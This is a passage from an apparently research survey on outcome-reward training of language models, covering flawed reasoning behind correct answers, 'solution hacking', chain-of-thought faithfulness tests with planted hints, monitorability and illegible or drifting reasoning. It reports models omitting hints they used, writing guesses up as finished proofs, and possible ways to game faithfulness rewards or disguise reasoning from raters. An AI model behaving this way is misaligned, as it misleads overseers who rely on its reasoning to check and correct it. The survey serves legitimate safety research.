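Mang and colleagues then tried to remove these flaws through training. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics had to be fair to any valid method, and they required what the six kinds of false positive lack, such as an explicit link between one step and the next. The team trained a small reward model to match Gemini's marks, then replaced the answer check with that model's marks, which serve as a process reward for the whole solution.

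Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and the gap between the standard and verified scores narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, and neglected preconditions roughly halved. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer and more detailed solutions.

The human labels show a much smaller effect. Of the rubric-trained model's 457 right answers, 153 (33%) rested on flawed steps, compared with 38% for the outcome-trained model. This difference could be due to chance. Sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, so the training helped, but mostly by adding good solutions rather than removing flawed ones. The overall share may also understate the progress, since the rubric-trained model probably solved harder problems, where flaws are more common. The counts of miracle steps and other errors exclude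 solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they don't cover every flaw.

The results also depend on how reliably Gemini judges solutions. The team reports that Gemini wrongly flags few solutions as flawed, but in their comparison with human labels, 93 of its 388 flags were wrong. It accepted only 9 of 304 flawed solutions, though each problem gets 1,024 attempts. If 100 of those attempts reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, Gemini would wrongly accept about three at that rate, and one is enough to count the problem as verified. Verified Pass@1024 may therefore be too high for both models.

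Gemini also wrote the marking schemes and scored the examples for the reward model. The human check found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model, but it did not show whether the gain came from the marking schemes or from the help of a stronger model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that having Gemini score every step directly would have cost too much. They tested only mathematics.

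### Whether outcome training reduces the flaws

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* reports the most encouraging measurements. Wen and colleagues tested their prediction that outcome training favours correct chains of thought, hoping to settle a dispute over whether RLVR only makes a model use its existing abilities more often. Some researchers had concluded that it does, because a model gives more right answers on the first try after RLVR, but the untrained model often catches up with enough tries. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's right answers were lucky, so they used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which works like Verified Pass@N.

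One study compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after outcome training, with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed well ahead for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the original model's training data cutoff. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

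Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. This share rose from the first few updates and kept rising, on both easy and hard problems. But after 180 training steps, when the model got most of the easy problems right every time, a "substantial fraction" of its responses to them still had flawed reasoning. Training on an outcome reward should stall on problems the model always gets right, because every attempt earns the same reward.

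So Wen and colleagues don't really contradict Mang and colleagues, who measured how many flaws remained after training, not whether the share had fallen. Wen and colleagues' results conflict more sharply with those of Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems in *FAPO*. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers rested on flawed steps throughout training.

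How each team averaged its results could explain some of this. Suppose a model starts with 100 right answers to easy problems, 25 of them flawed, and 20 right answers to hard problems, 12 of them flawed. After training, it has 120 right answers to easy problems, 24 of them flawed, and 60 to hard problems, 30 of them flawed. The flawed share has fallen from 25% to 20% on easy problems and from 60% to 50% on hard ones, but the overall share has only fallen from 31% to 30% because more of the right answers now come from hard problems. Wen and colleagues averaged over problems and reported easy and hard ones separately, which makes such progress easier to see. Ding and colleagues found that flaws are most common on problems a model rarely gets right.

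The starting models also differed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is much smaller and already had extensive specialised training in mathematics. That training may have left mainly shortcuts that work about as often as sound reasoning, and an outcome reward does little to remove such shortcuts.

The judges are another possible source of error. Ding and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter judge, four times the size of the one that Wen and colleagues used. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed flawed proofs more often than frontier models did, by 13.3 percentage points on average. In some cases, the judge repeated the flawed argument word for word and approved it. A judge that is equally lenient throughout training wouldn't create a false upward trend, but one that is easier to fool with long, fluent solutions might, if training makes solutions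 longer and more fluent. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by judging each chain several times, reporting results under a strict rule that required every verdict to be favourable, and checking some of the hardest cases by hand.

Judges can also be too harsh. Ding and colleagues found that several models flagged trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an automatic grader sometimes gave a correct proof almost no marks because the model that wrote it had first tried and abandoned another approach.

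*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tests reasoning without a judge by deleting the last tenth of a chain of thought that led to a right answer and having the same model continue from there. If the reasoning had nearly settled the question, most continuations should reach the same answer. For short chains from two recent 30-billion-parameter models, they often didn't, which suggests that the original answer was partly a guess. The test measures whether the reasoning was conclusive, so it would miss a false rule that reliably leads to the right answer.

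Longer training could help or hurt. Wen and colleagues saw slow improvement for as long as they trained. But *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies a group of problems on which reasoning quality stayed low throughout training, even in responses with right answers. In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that flaws can build up when a model trains repeatedly on its own past successes. Some of those successes were lucky, and repeating them taught the model systematic errors, such as inserting invalid blocks of code into mathematics solutions.

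None of these teams changed one factor at a time, so nobody can say how much each factor matters. Most likely, outcome training usually improves reasoning on problems the model can learn to solve properly, but leaves a sizeable share of solutions flawed.

### What human graders find in proofs

Competition judges apply a stricter standard than most model judges. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with experience at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level graded 5,062 proofs by six models. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

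The collection includes problems with a definite final answer, so the team could compare how often models got the answer right with how often they also proved it. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Two models with similar scores on an answer-only test could therefore differ a lot in how often they support their answers with valid proofs.

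Pure proof problems have no separate answer to guess, so weak reasoning leads directly to failure. In *GTBench* (2026), human experts accepted 81% of GPT-5's proofs in graduate-level graph theory, while every other model produced a correct proof less than a third of the time. The weaker models often reached the key intermediate step but failed to finish the argument.

Human graders also reveal which errors model judges miss. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that model judges were too lenient with university-level proofs and gave marks for coherent mathematics that was irrelevant to the problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* manually reviewed the 20 largest grading disagreements and found that 80% involved proofs that were well presented but had fundamental logical errors.

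### Measurements on the models of 2026

The models in those studies are now old. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems by eleven models, most of them much newer. They looked for solution hacking, their term for reaching the right answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test. For example, a model might guess a formula from memory and check only that it fits the given numbers. Three models voted on whether each solution was a hack, but none voted on its own solutions.

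| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (an older model, for comparison) | 10.1% | 44.1% |

The judges flagged solutions to harder problems much more often. Across right and wrong answers, they flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. They flagged successive versions of GPT and Gemini less often. The same was true of Claude Opus until version 4.8, which they flagged more often than 4.7. All of these models predate GPT-6 Astra.

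These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a shortcut can be valid. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root of that number, tested the primes nearby and found six that worked. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the expected number theory with a search. But every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so multiplying the six primes together proves the answer is right, and a mathematician would probably accept the solution.

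The judges also missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions in a sample that experts had labelled. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, which is true for the sample, where experts found hacks in about 35% of solutions. But with the same error rates, the judges would overstate any true rate below about 30%, because there would be more clean solutions to flag by mistake. The judges flagged so few textbook solutions that their error rates clearly vary, and the lower figures in the table could be too high or too low.

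Ren and colleagues then told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest version of this instruction, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Shortcuts had inflated the scores, as the team concludes, but the share of answers that were right and not flagged also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. About two fifths of the lost accuracy therefore came from a drop in right answers with reasoning the judges considered sound.

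Better judges would help, and even frontier models are uneven at finding flawed steps. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested them on competition solutions in which people had marked the steps that were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of those steps. GPT-5.4 did considerably better, and a panel of three copies of a weaker open model outperformed Opus at a fraction of the cost.

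### Flaws that graders can see

Nearly all of these studies depend on reading the solution, so they count flaws that the model left visible. Graders could read Claude's trial and error on the equation with a and b. One model in Ren and colleagues' collection wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer. The answer check rewarded these failures of reasoning, but the text did not conceal them.

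A response with a clean derivation counts as sound even if the model recalled the answer, so the rates could miss many such cases. When miracle steps fell by 71%, the model may have stopped jumping to answers it already had, or it may have learned to fill in plausible steps before them. The rubric reward would favour either change. Repeating the direct-answer probe on the rubric-trained model wouldn't show which one happened, because a model can have an answer available and still derive it properly. A better test would alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

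## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A grader can't tell from reading a solution whether the model derived it or recalled it, so researchers use experiments to find out. In some, they change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes too. In others, they add a hint to the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Researchers developed both tests in 2023 and have since used them to study how outcome training affects written reasoning.

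The results matter to anyone who treats a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers presented chain of thought as a way to interpret a model.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer. If the answer no longer changes after the first sentence, the later sentences didn't produce it. In the corruption test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

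In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The corrupted chain of thought had 20% in place of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the correct figure, so the model was relying on the chain of thought.

On other questions, the model hardly relied on its written reasoning. The truncation score below is roughly the chance that cutting the reasoning short changes the answer, averaged over the cutting points.

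| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Truncation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The model could already answer the easy science questions, so the chain of thought could add little. But how much a model relies on the chain doesn't depend only on how much the chain helps. On the logic exam, the chain often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

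How much answers depended on the written reasoning also varied with model size. On seven of the eight sets, the 175-billion-parameter model less often changed its answer after reasoning than a 13-billion-parameter one did. In a separate test on sums, models relied less on the written reasoning when they were larger and when the sums were easier. Written reasoning that a weaker model depends on may therefore not affect a stronger model's answer.

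Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots to test whether the model benefited simply from having more tokens to compute with. Accuracy didn't rise. Paraphrasing the chain of thought also made little difference, which suggests that the model wasn't storing information in the exact wording.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. If a model can reach the answer with or without its written reasoning, cutting that reasoning makes no difference, even if the model used it in the original run. A model that corrects a planted mistake will also keep its answer, although it is reading the written reasoning closely. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

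*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later looked for the answer in the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. It used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations. On easy MMLU questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor could work it out from the text. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU, with similar accuracy. It saved only up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, so more of the reasoning there apparently contributed to the answer. The models backtracked almost only in responses where the probes' predictions shifted sharply, so the backtracking seems to reflect real uncertainty.

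A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, addressed this by changing the activations directly. They studied decisions about whether to call an external tool, which a probe could sometimes predict before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, between 7% and 79% of decisions reversed, depending on the model and the test. The model's written reasoning then often justified the reversed decision.

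### What outcome training does to reliance

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the truncation test into a score that they could track during training. They call it Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let p_k be the probability that a model gives its answer after only the first k tokens of its chain, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

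CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 0.95 from start to finish, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.95 for the second half, CIR is about 0.31, using logarithms to base 2. It would be about 0.62 if the jump came at the very end, so a chain that finds the answer early and then checks it gets a lower score than one that finds it late.

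Their other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. The team deletes the stated answer from the chain and gives the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they don't.

Neither score measures whether the reasoning is valid. Reasoning that uses the false rule for the equation would score high on both, since the answer depends on it and a reader can follow it. The recalled solution would have a CIR near 0, but its SR would be 1 because the algebra is complete.

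Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no earlier training in long reasoning, separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle. They rewarded only the answer. CIR fell on 19 kinds of puzzle and SR on 17. By the end, 18 kinds had a CIR below 0.1, so cutting the chain of reasoning hardly affected the answer. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

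In one extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here" as its entire chain of thought. The prompt had used those words as a placeholder for the reasoning.

To find out whether the models needed their chains, the team trained other copies to answer immediately. On puzzles where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned were on average about 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other puzzles, the copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. The unused chains were generally those that didn't increase the reward, as expected when reward depends only on the outcome.

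Where the model did need to reason, the same kind of training had the opposite effect. On the hardest level of a standard mathematics collection, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. These results suggest that outcome training makes a model rely on its chain when doing so raises the reward, and otherwise lets the chain lose its connection to the answer. But all of the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model would probably need its chain on fewer of these tasks.

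### Training the answer to depend on the chain

Yu and colleagues found two ways to stop the drift. One was to train the model to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out, before applying the usual outcome reward. They tested this on eight puzzles with scores near zero. Without the imitation stage, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 and accuracy stalled at around 30%. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. With 512 examples, SR rose to about 0.75, but CIR didn't rise further. The larger sets of examples also brought accuracy to between roughly 50% and 63%. This suggests that the model had mainly been failing to produce reasoning worth using, rather than ignoring good reasoning.

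The other method needed no examples. The team added CIR or SR to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + weight × CIR (or SR)

A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either score generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The chains contained more concrete steps and calculations, but their wording became less varied. The extra reward didn't reliably help on puzzles the model could almost never solve, because it adds no information about how to solve them.

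A model could also learn to game these scores. The most obvious way to raise SR is to copy the question into the chain, so that GPT-4o mini no longer needs it separately. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question as well, and the gains remained. A model could raise CIR by making its answer depend on a cue near the end of the chain, even if the earlier steps had no effect on the answer. The team didn't report a test for this.

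Results from models that answer questions about images are less encouraging. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning generally made reasoning less faithful even as it improved accuracy. Rewarding correct answers only when they matched the chain of thought kept the two consistent. But in some of these runs, the model ended up relying on shortcuts and didn't learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

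*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also requires that such methods not make a model better able to hide its reasoning selectively, but it says no training objective can guarantee this. A high score during training is therefore weak evidence about situations where the model would gain from a misleading chain of thought.

### Planting a hint

Truncation shows whether an answer depends on the chain, but a chain can influence the answer and still leave out something important. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the prompt contained worked examples that biased the model toward a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its chains gave other reasons and didn't mention the examples.

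Later versions of the test usually insert a hint that points to one option. The hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor favours B, a metadata tag containing the answer, or code that seems to come from the grading system. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic applied this test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the Anthropic study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and GPQA questions with six types of hint added. The study is among the main sources for the view that leading models often give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning.

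METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) repeated an earlier version of this test, from Anthropic's safety report for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and got the same results for that model. But METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, thought the design had two weaknesses. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could pick the hinted option by guessing. The hints were also so simple that a model could get the answer from them without writing anything, and so had no need to discuss them.

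METR therefore switched to mathematics problems with whole-number answers, choosing ones the model had failed in all ten attempts. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One harder clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. If the model gets such a problem right with a clue, it almost certainly used the clue, and it may have needed its chain of thought to decode it.

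METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models couldn't use the clue without writing out their reasoning. In only three of them, the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked it out. A chain of thought passed if it showed the decoding steps, even if it gave a false source for them. For example, METR says a model would pass if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream and then did the arithmetic. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models didn't reliably provide one, even for complex clues.

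The prompts may also have made the models mention the clues more often than they otherwise would, as METR acknowledges. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used what it calls a "rather unnatural" prompt to get the models to use them.

Still, the use of a clue was usually detectable even when the chain of thought didn't mention it. METR gave another model the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had really solved the problem. This second model caught 99.3% of the cases where the solver had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest solutions. A chain of thought that jumps to the answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious even if it never mentions where the answer came from.

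### Newer models and harder hints

METR's models date from 2025. Dhoot (2026), in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, each on 60 GPQA questions it could usually answer. All the hints pointed to wrong options. With simple hints, every model picked the hinted option and left the hint unmentioned more often than it would have picked that option anyway. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, the largest difference was 5 points.

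This doesn't show that the models were more honest about hard hints, because they may have ignored those hints when decoding took effort. Dhoot therefore measured separately how much each model needed its chain of thought to decode each kind of hint. Most models needed it to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't, so the same hint may force one model to reason openly but not another.

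Across all combinations of model and hint in this second experiment, models that followed a hint mentioned it more than 70% of the time, even when they could have decoded it silently. Dhoot suspects that training has inclined them to write their reasoning down. If so, further training could remove that inclination.

### A gain that depends on the data

The Anthropic study also reported that outcome training made chains of thought more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated when this happens. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on different kinds of data, rewarding correct answers and adding a small reward for the right format. A monitor then read the chains and judged whether a hint had influenced each answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises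 both missed hints and false alarms.

| Training data | Largest gain in updates 0–300 | Further gain in updates 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best result in the first 300 updates, and picking the best of several noisy measurements tends to exaggerate an improvement. The differences between the rows are more informative. Training on instruction-following data, which rewards a model for meeting explicit constraints, worked best early, while training on a broad mixture kept helping for longer. Science training made Qwen3-4B worse on several of the tests.

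After training on the other subjects, another 600 updates on instruction-following data raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the DeepSeek model. Some of the gain could come from the extra training itself, since the comparison models didn't receive another 600 updates on other data.

The DeepSeek model also scored higher after training on easy mathematics problems, averaging 0.39, than after training on hard ones, averaging 0.21. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved the hard problems too rarely for the reward to give it consistent habits. Raising the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, even though performance improved slightly.

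These gains are compatible with the decline in CIR on many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles, because CIR measures how much the answer depends on the chain, while Xiong and colleagues' score measures how reliably the chain mentions hints. A model could start mentioning every hint even if its answer doesn't depend on the chain. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats influence on the answer and faithfulness as separate properties that may need separate training.

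Xiong and colleagues found signs of this separation. They measured attention, which the network uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Models with higher scores attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and often attended less to the reasoning while answering. Because the hint is in the prompt, greater attention to the prompt could raise the score without making the reasoning more important. They warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

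Their other check was more reassuring. They swapped the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and tested whether the final answer followed the new conclusion. Versions of Qwen3-4B that did well on the hint test usually did well on this one too, but the pattern was much less consistent for the DeepSeek model.

Xiong and colleagues' models had also already learned to write long chains of thought before the experiments, while Yu and colleagues' had not. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, training a model to imitate a few dozen good chains was enough to make CIR rise instead of fall. Commercial reasoning models usually get such training before reinforcement learning, so we probably can't infer much about them from the futoshiki model's empty chain.

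### Contradictions without a hint

Few users plant false hints in their questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for similar problems in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river X is south of place Y and whether Y is south of X. The correct answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other, so a model that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself.

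Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave contradictory answers about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing that "south of" had no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model favored "no" before it wrote the reasoning.

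The team counted a pair only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that kind of question. The share of pairs counted was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini and 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Ambiguous questions had inflated earlier figures, and the range across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5% as the team removed more of them.

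Some of the remaining contradictions may come from faulty recall. Changing the order of a question could change which facts a model recalls, and the model could then reason faithfully from wrong facts. In about half of the contradictory pairs, the models changed their facts but not their argument, for example by giving one film two release dates. In about 18%, they kept the facts and changed the argument, which faulty recall can't explain.

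Arcuschin and colleagues also studied 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem is to find every n for which there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although its written reasoning contained no such examination. Its final answer, n = 1, was correct. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step ruling out n ≥ 2 as invalid.

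This is closer to hiding a flaw than anything in the hint tests, because the model writes up a guess as finished work. But it is hard to attribute to outcome rewards, since such shortcuts appeared in models with and without RLVR. In all three pairs the team compared, the model trained to reason had a lower rate of shortcuts than the same developer's ordinary model. The models in a pair also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that RLVR caused the lower rate. Arcuschin and colleagues still expect such shortcuts to persist unless training methods change.

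### Why a model might leave out a cause

A model may fail to mention a hint because it had no need to write about it, so an unmentioned hint isn't necessarily a concealed one. Copying the letter B from a metadata tag, for example, takes no working. METR's results fit this explanation well, since the models nearly always wrote out their working when a clue required some.

The lack of any need for written working only partly explains why models leave hints out. In Dhoot's main experiment, no model needed written working to use the simple hints, yet the share of hint-following responses that didn't mention the hint varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 had the highest share. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but its share was only average. Something besides difficulty, most likely training, must affect whether a model mentions a hint that it could use without written working.

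A cause can also shape the chain without appearing in it as words. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), points out that Turpin and colleagues' result rules out a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain. It doesn't follow that the chain has no effect. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the two routes separately. Let q be the question and c the chain written for it, and let q_h and c_h be the versions with a hint. If p is the probability of the hinted option, then

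direct effect = p(q_h, c) − p(q, c)

indirect effect = p(q, c_h) − p(q, c)

To measure the indirect effect, meaning how much a hint changes the answer by changing the reasoning, the researchers took chains that a model wrote after seeing the hint but that never mention it, and attached them to the same question without the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, these chains made the hinted option significantly more likely for all three small models and on all three sets of questions.

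Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many chains that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They are right that such chains do influence the answer. But a model that generates new arguments for the professor's choice, and then bases its answer on them, would also show an indirect effect. A reader would see sensible reasons for B and not know that the professor's opinion had prompted them. That may be worse for monitoring than a chain that has no influence on the answer.

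They also sampled many chains per question, reasoning that a hint left out for lack of space should turn up in some of them. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it reached nearly 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. If each chain mentioned the hint only 13% of the time, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time. A monitor usually gets only one chain, so the 90% figure overstates how often it would see the hint mentioned. For the metadata hint and a visual marker, extra samples hardly increased the small models' chance of mentioning the hint.

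Their automatic judge was also weak. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found just 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated part of the analysis on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

The remaining possibility is that training has discouraged the model from mentioning the cause. Lanham and colleagues raised this in 2023, suggesting that training on human preferences might lead a model to disguise reasoning that raters would mark down. This is hard to check. For example, one of Anthropic's hints is a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to a system and that the correct answer is A. If the model answers A without comment, it may have had no reason to discuss a single letter, or earlier training may have penalised it for admitting to cheating. The written reasoning would look the same in both cases. To distinguish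 them, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for the admission and compare what they write.

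## How reasoning becomes unreadable or goes unwritten

Flawed reasoning can also become hidden when nobody penalises a model for showing it. An outcome reward doesn't depend on whether a person can understand the chain of thought, so the chain of thought only has to be useful to the model that continues from it. If a model reasoned in a private code that it could read as well as English, it would reach the same answers and earn the same rewards, but a person couldn't check its steps. The rewards would also stay the same if the model reached those answers by reasoning in its activations and wrote down only part of that reasoning.

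Researchers use the term "language drift" for reasoning that moves away from ordinary language. It seems to have different causes from unwritten reasoning, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### Gibberish before a fluent answer

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined the legibility of 14 models' reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote passages that mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then returned to coherent prose in their final responses. The reasoning of Claude models was notably more legible.

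R1 and R1-Zero both return suddenly to fluent prose in their final responses. R1's rewards could help explain this, because its helpfulness was judged only on the final response, but R1-Zero's training didn't judge helpfulness. R1-Zero may write fluent responses simply because it learned to from its original training text, and the answer check didn't penalize fluent prose.

Reasoning chains became less legible as questions got harder, and larger models tended to write less legible chains than smaller ones trained the same way. When Jose cut chains short at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible text helped the models answer correctly. The figure may overstate how much it helped, since cutting a chain also removes any readable reasoning that would have come later.

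The study's possible explanations for the odd passages include steganography (a hidden code), side effects of training that serve no function, and vestigial text left over from earlier in training. The last explanation is plausible because training on a successful response also reinforces the tokens that contributed nothing to it.

Some ordinary words drift from their usual meanings in models' reasoning. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese news feature, reports observations by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who reads the unreleased chains of leading models. During training, words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more common than in normal English. Schoen estimates that they have roughly their usual meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. "Craft" often seems to mark the point where a model stops reasoning and starts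 composing its response. Schoen thinks this drift happens because nothing in training pushes the chain towards standard English.

A model's reasoning can also drift back to the language that dominated its original training data. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found this drift in multilingual models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems in Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. An English-speaking monitor might welcome this, but a Ukrainian user might no longer be able to follow the reasoning.

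### What the drift theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, try to establish when drift is possible and what it would cost to prevent it. Let H(c, a | q) be the probability that human language use would produce the chain c and the answer a in reply to the question q, and let π(c, a | q) be the model's probability for the same output. They define language drift as

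LD(π) = average over q of Σ H(c, a | q) × ln [H(c, a | q) / π(c, a | q)]

where the sum runs over every possible chain and answer. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows when the model gives very little probability to something people might well write. Nobody can calculate H, but the proofs only need it to exist.

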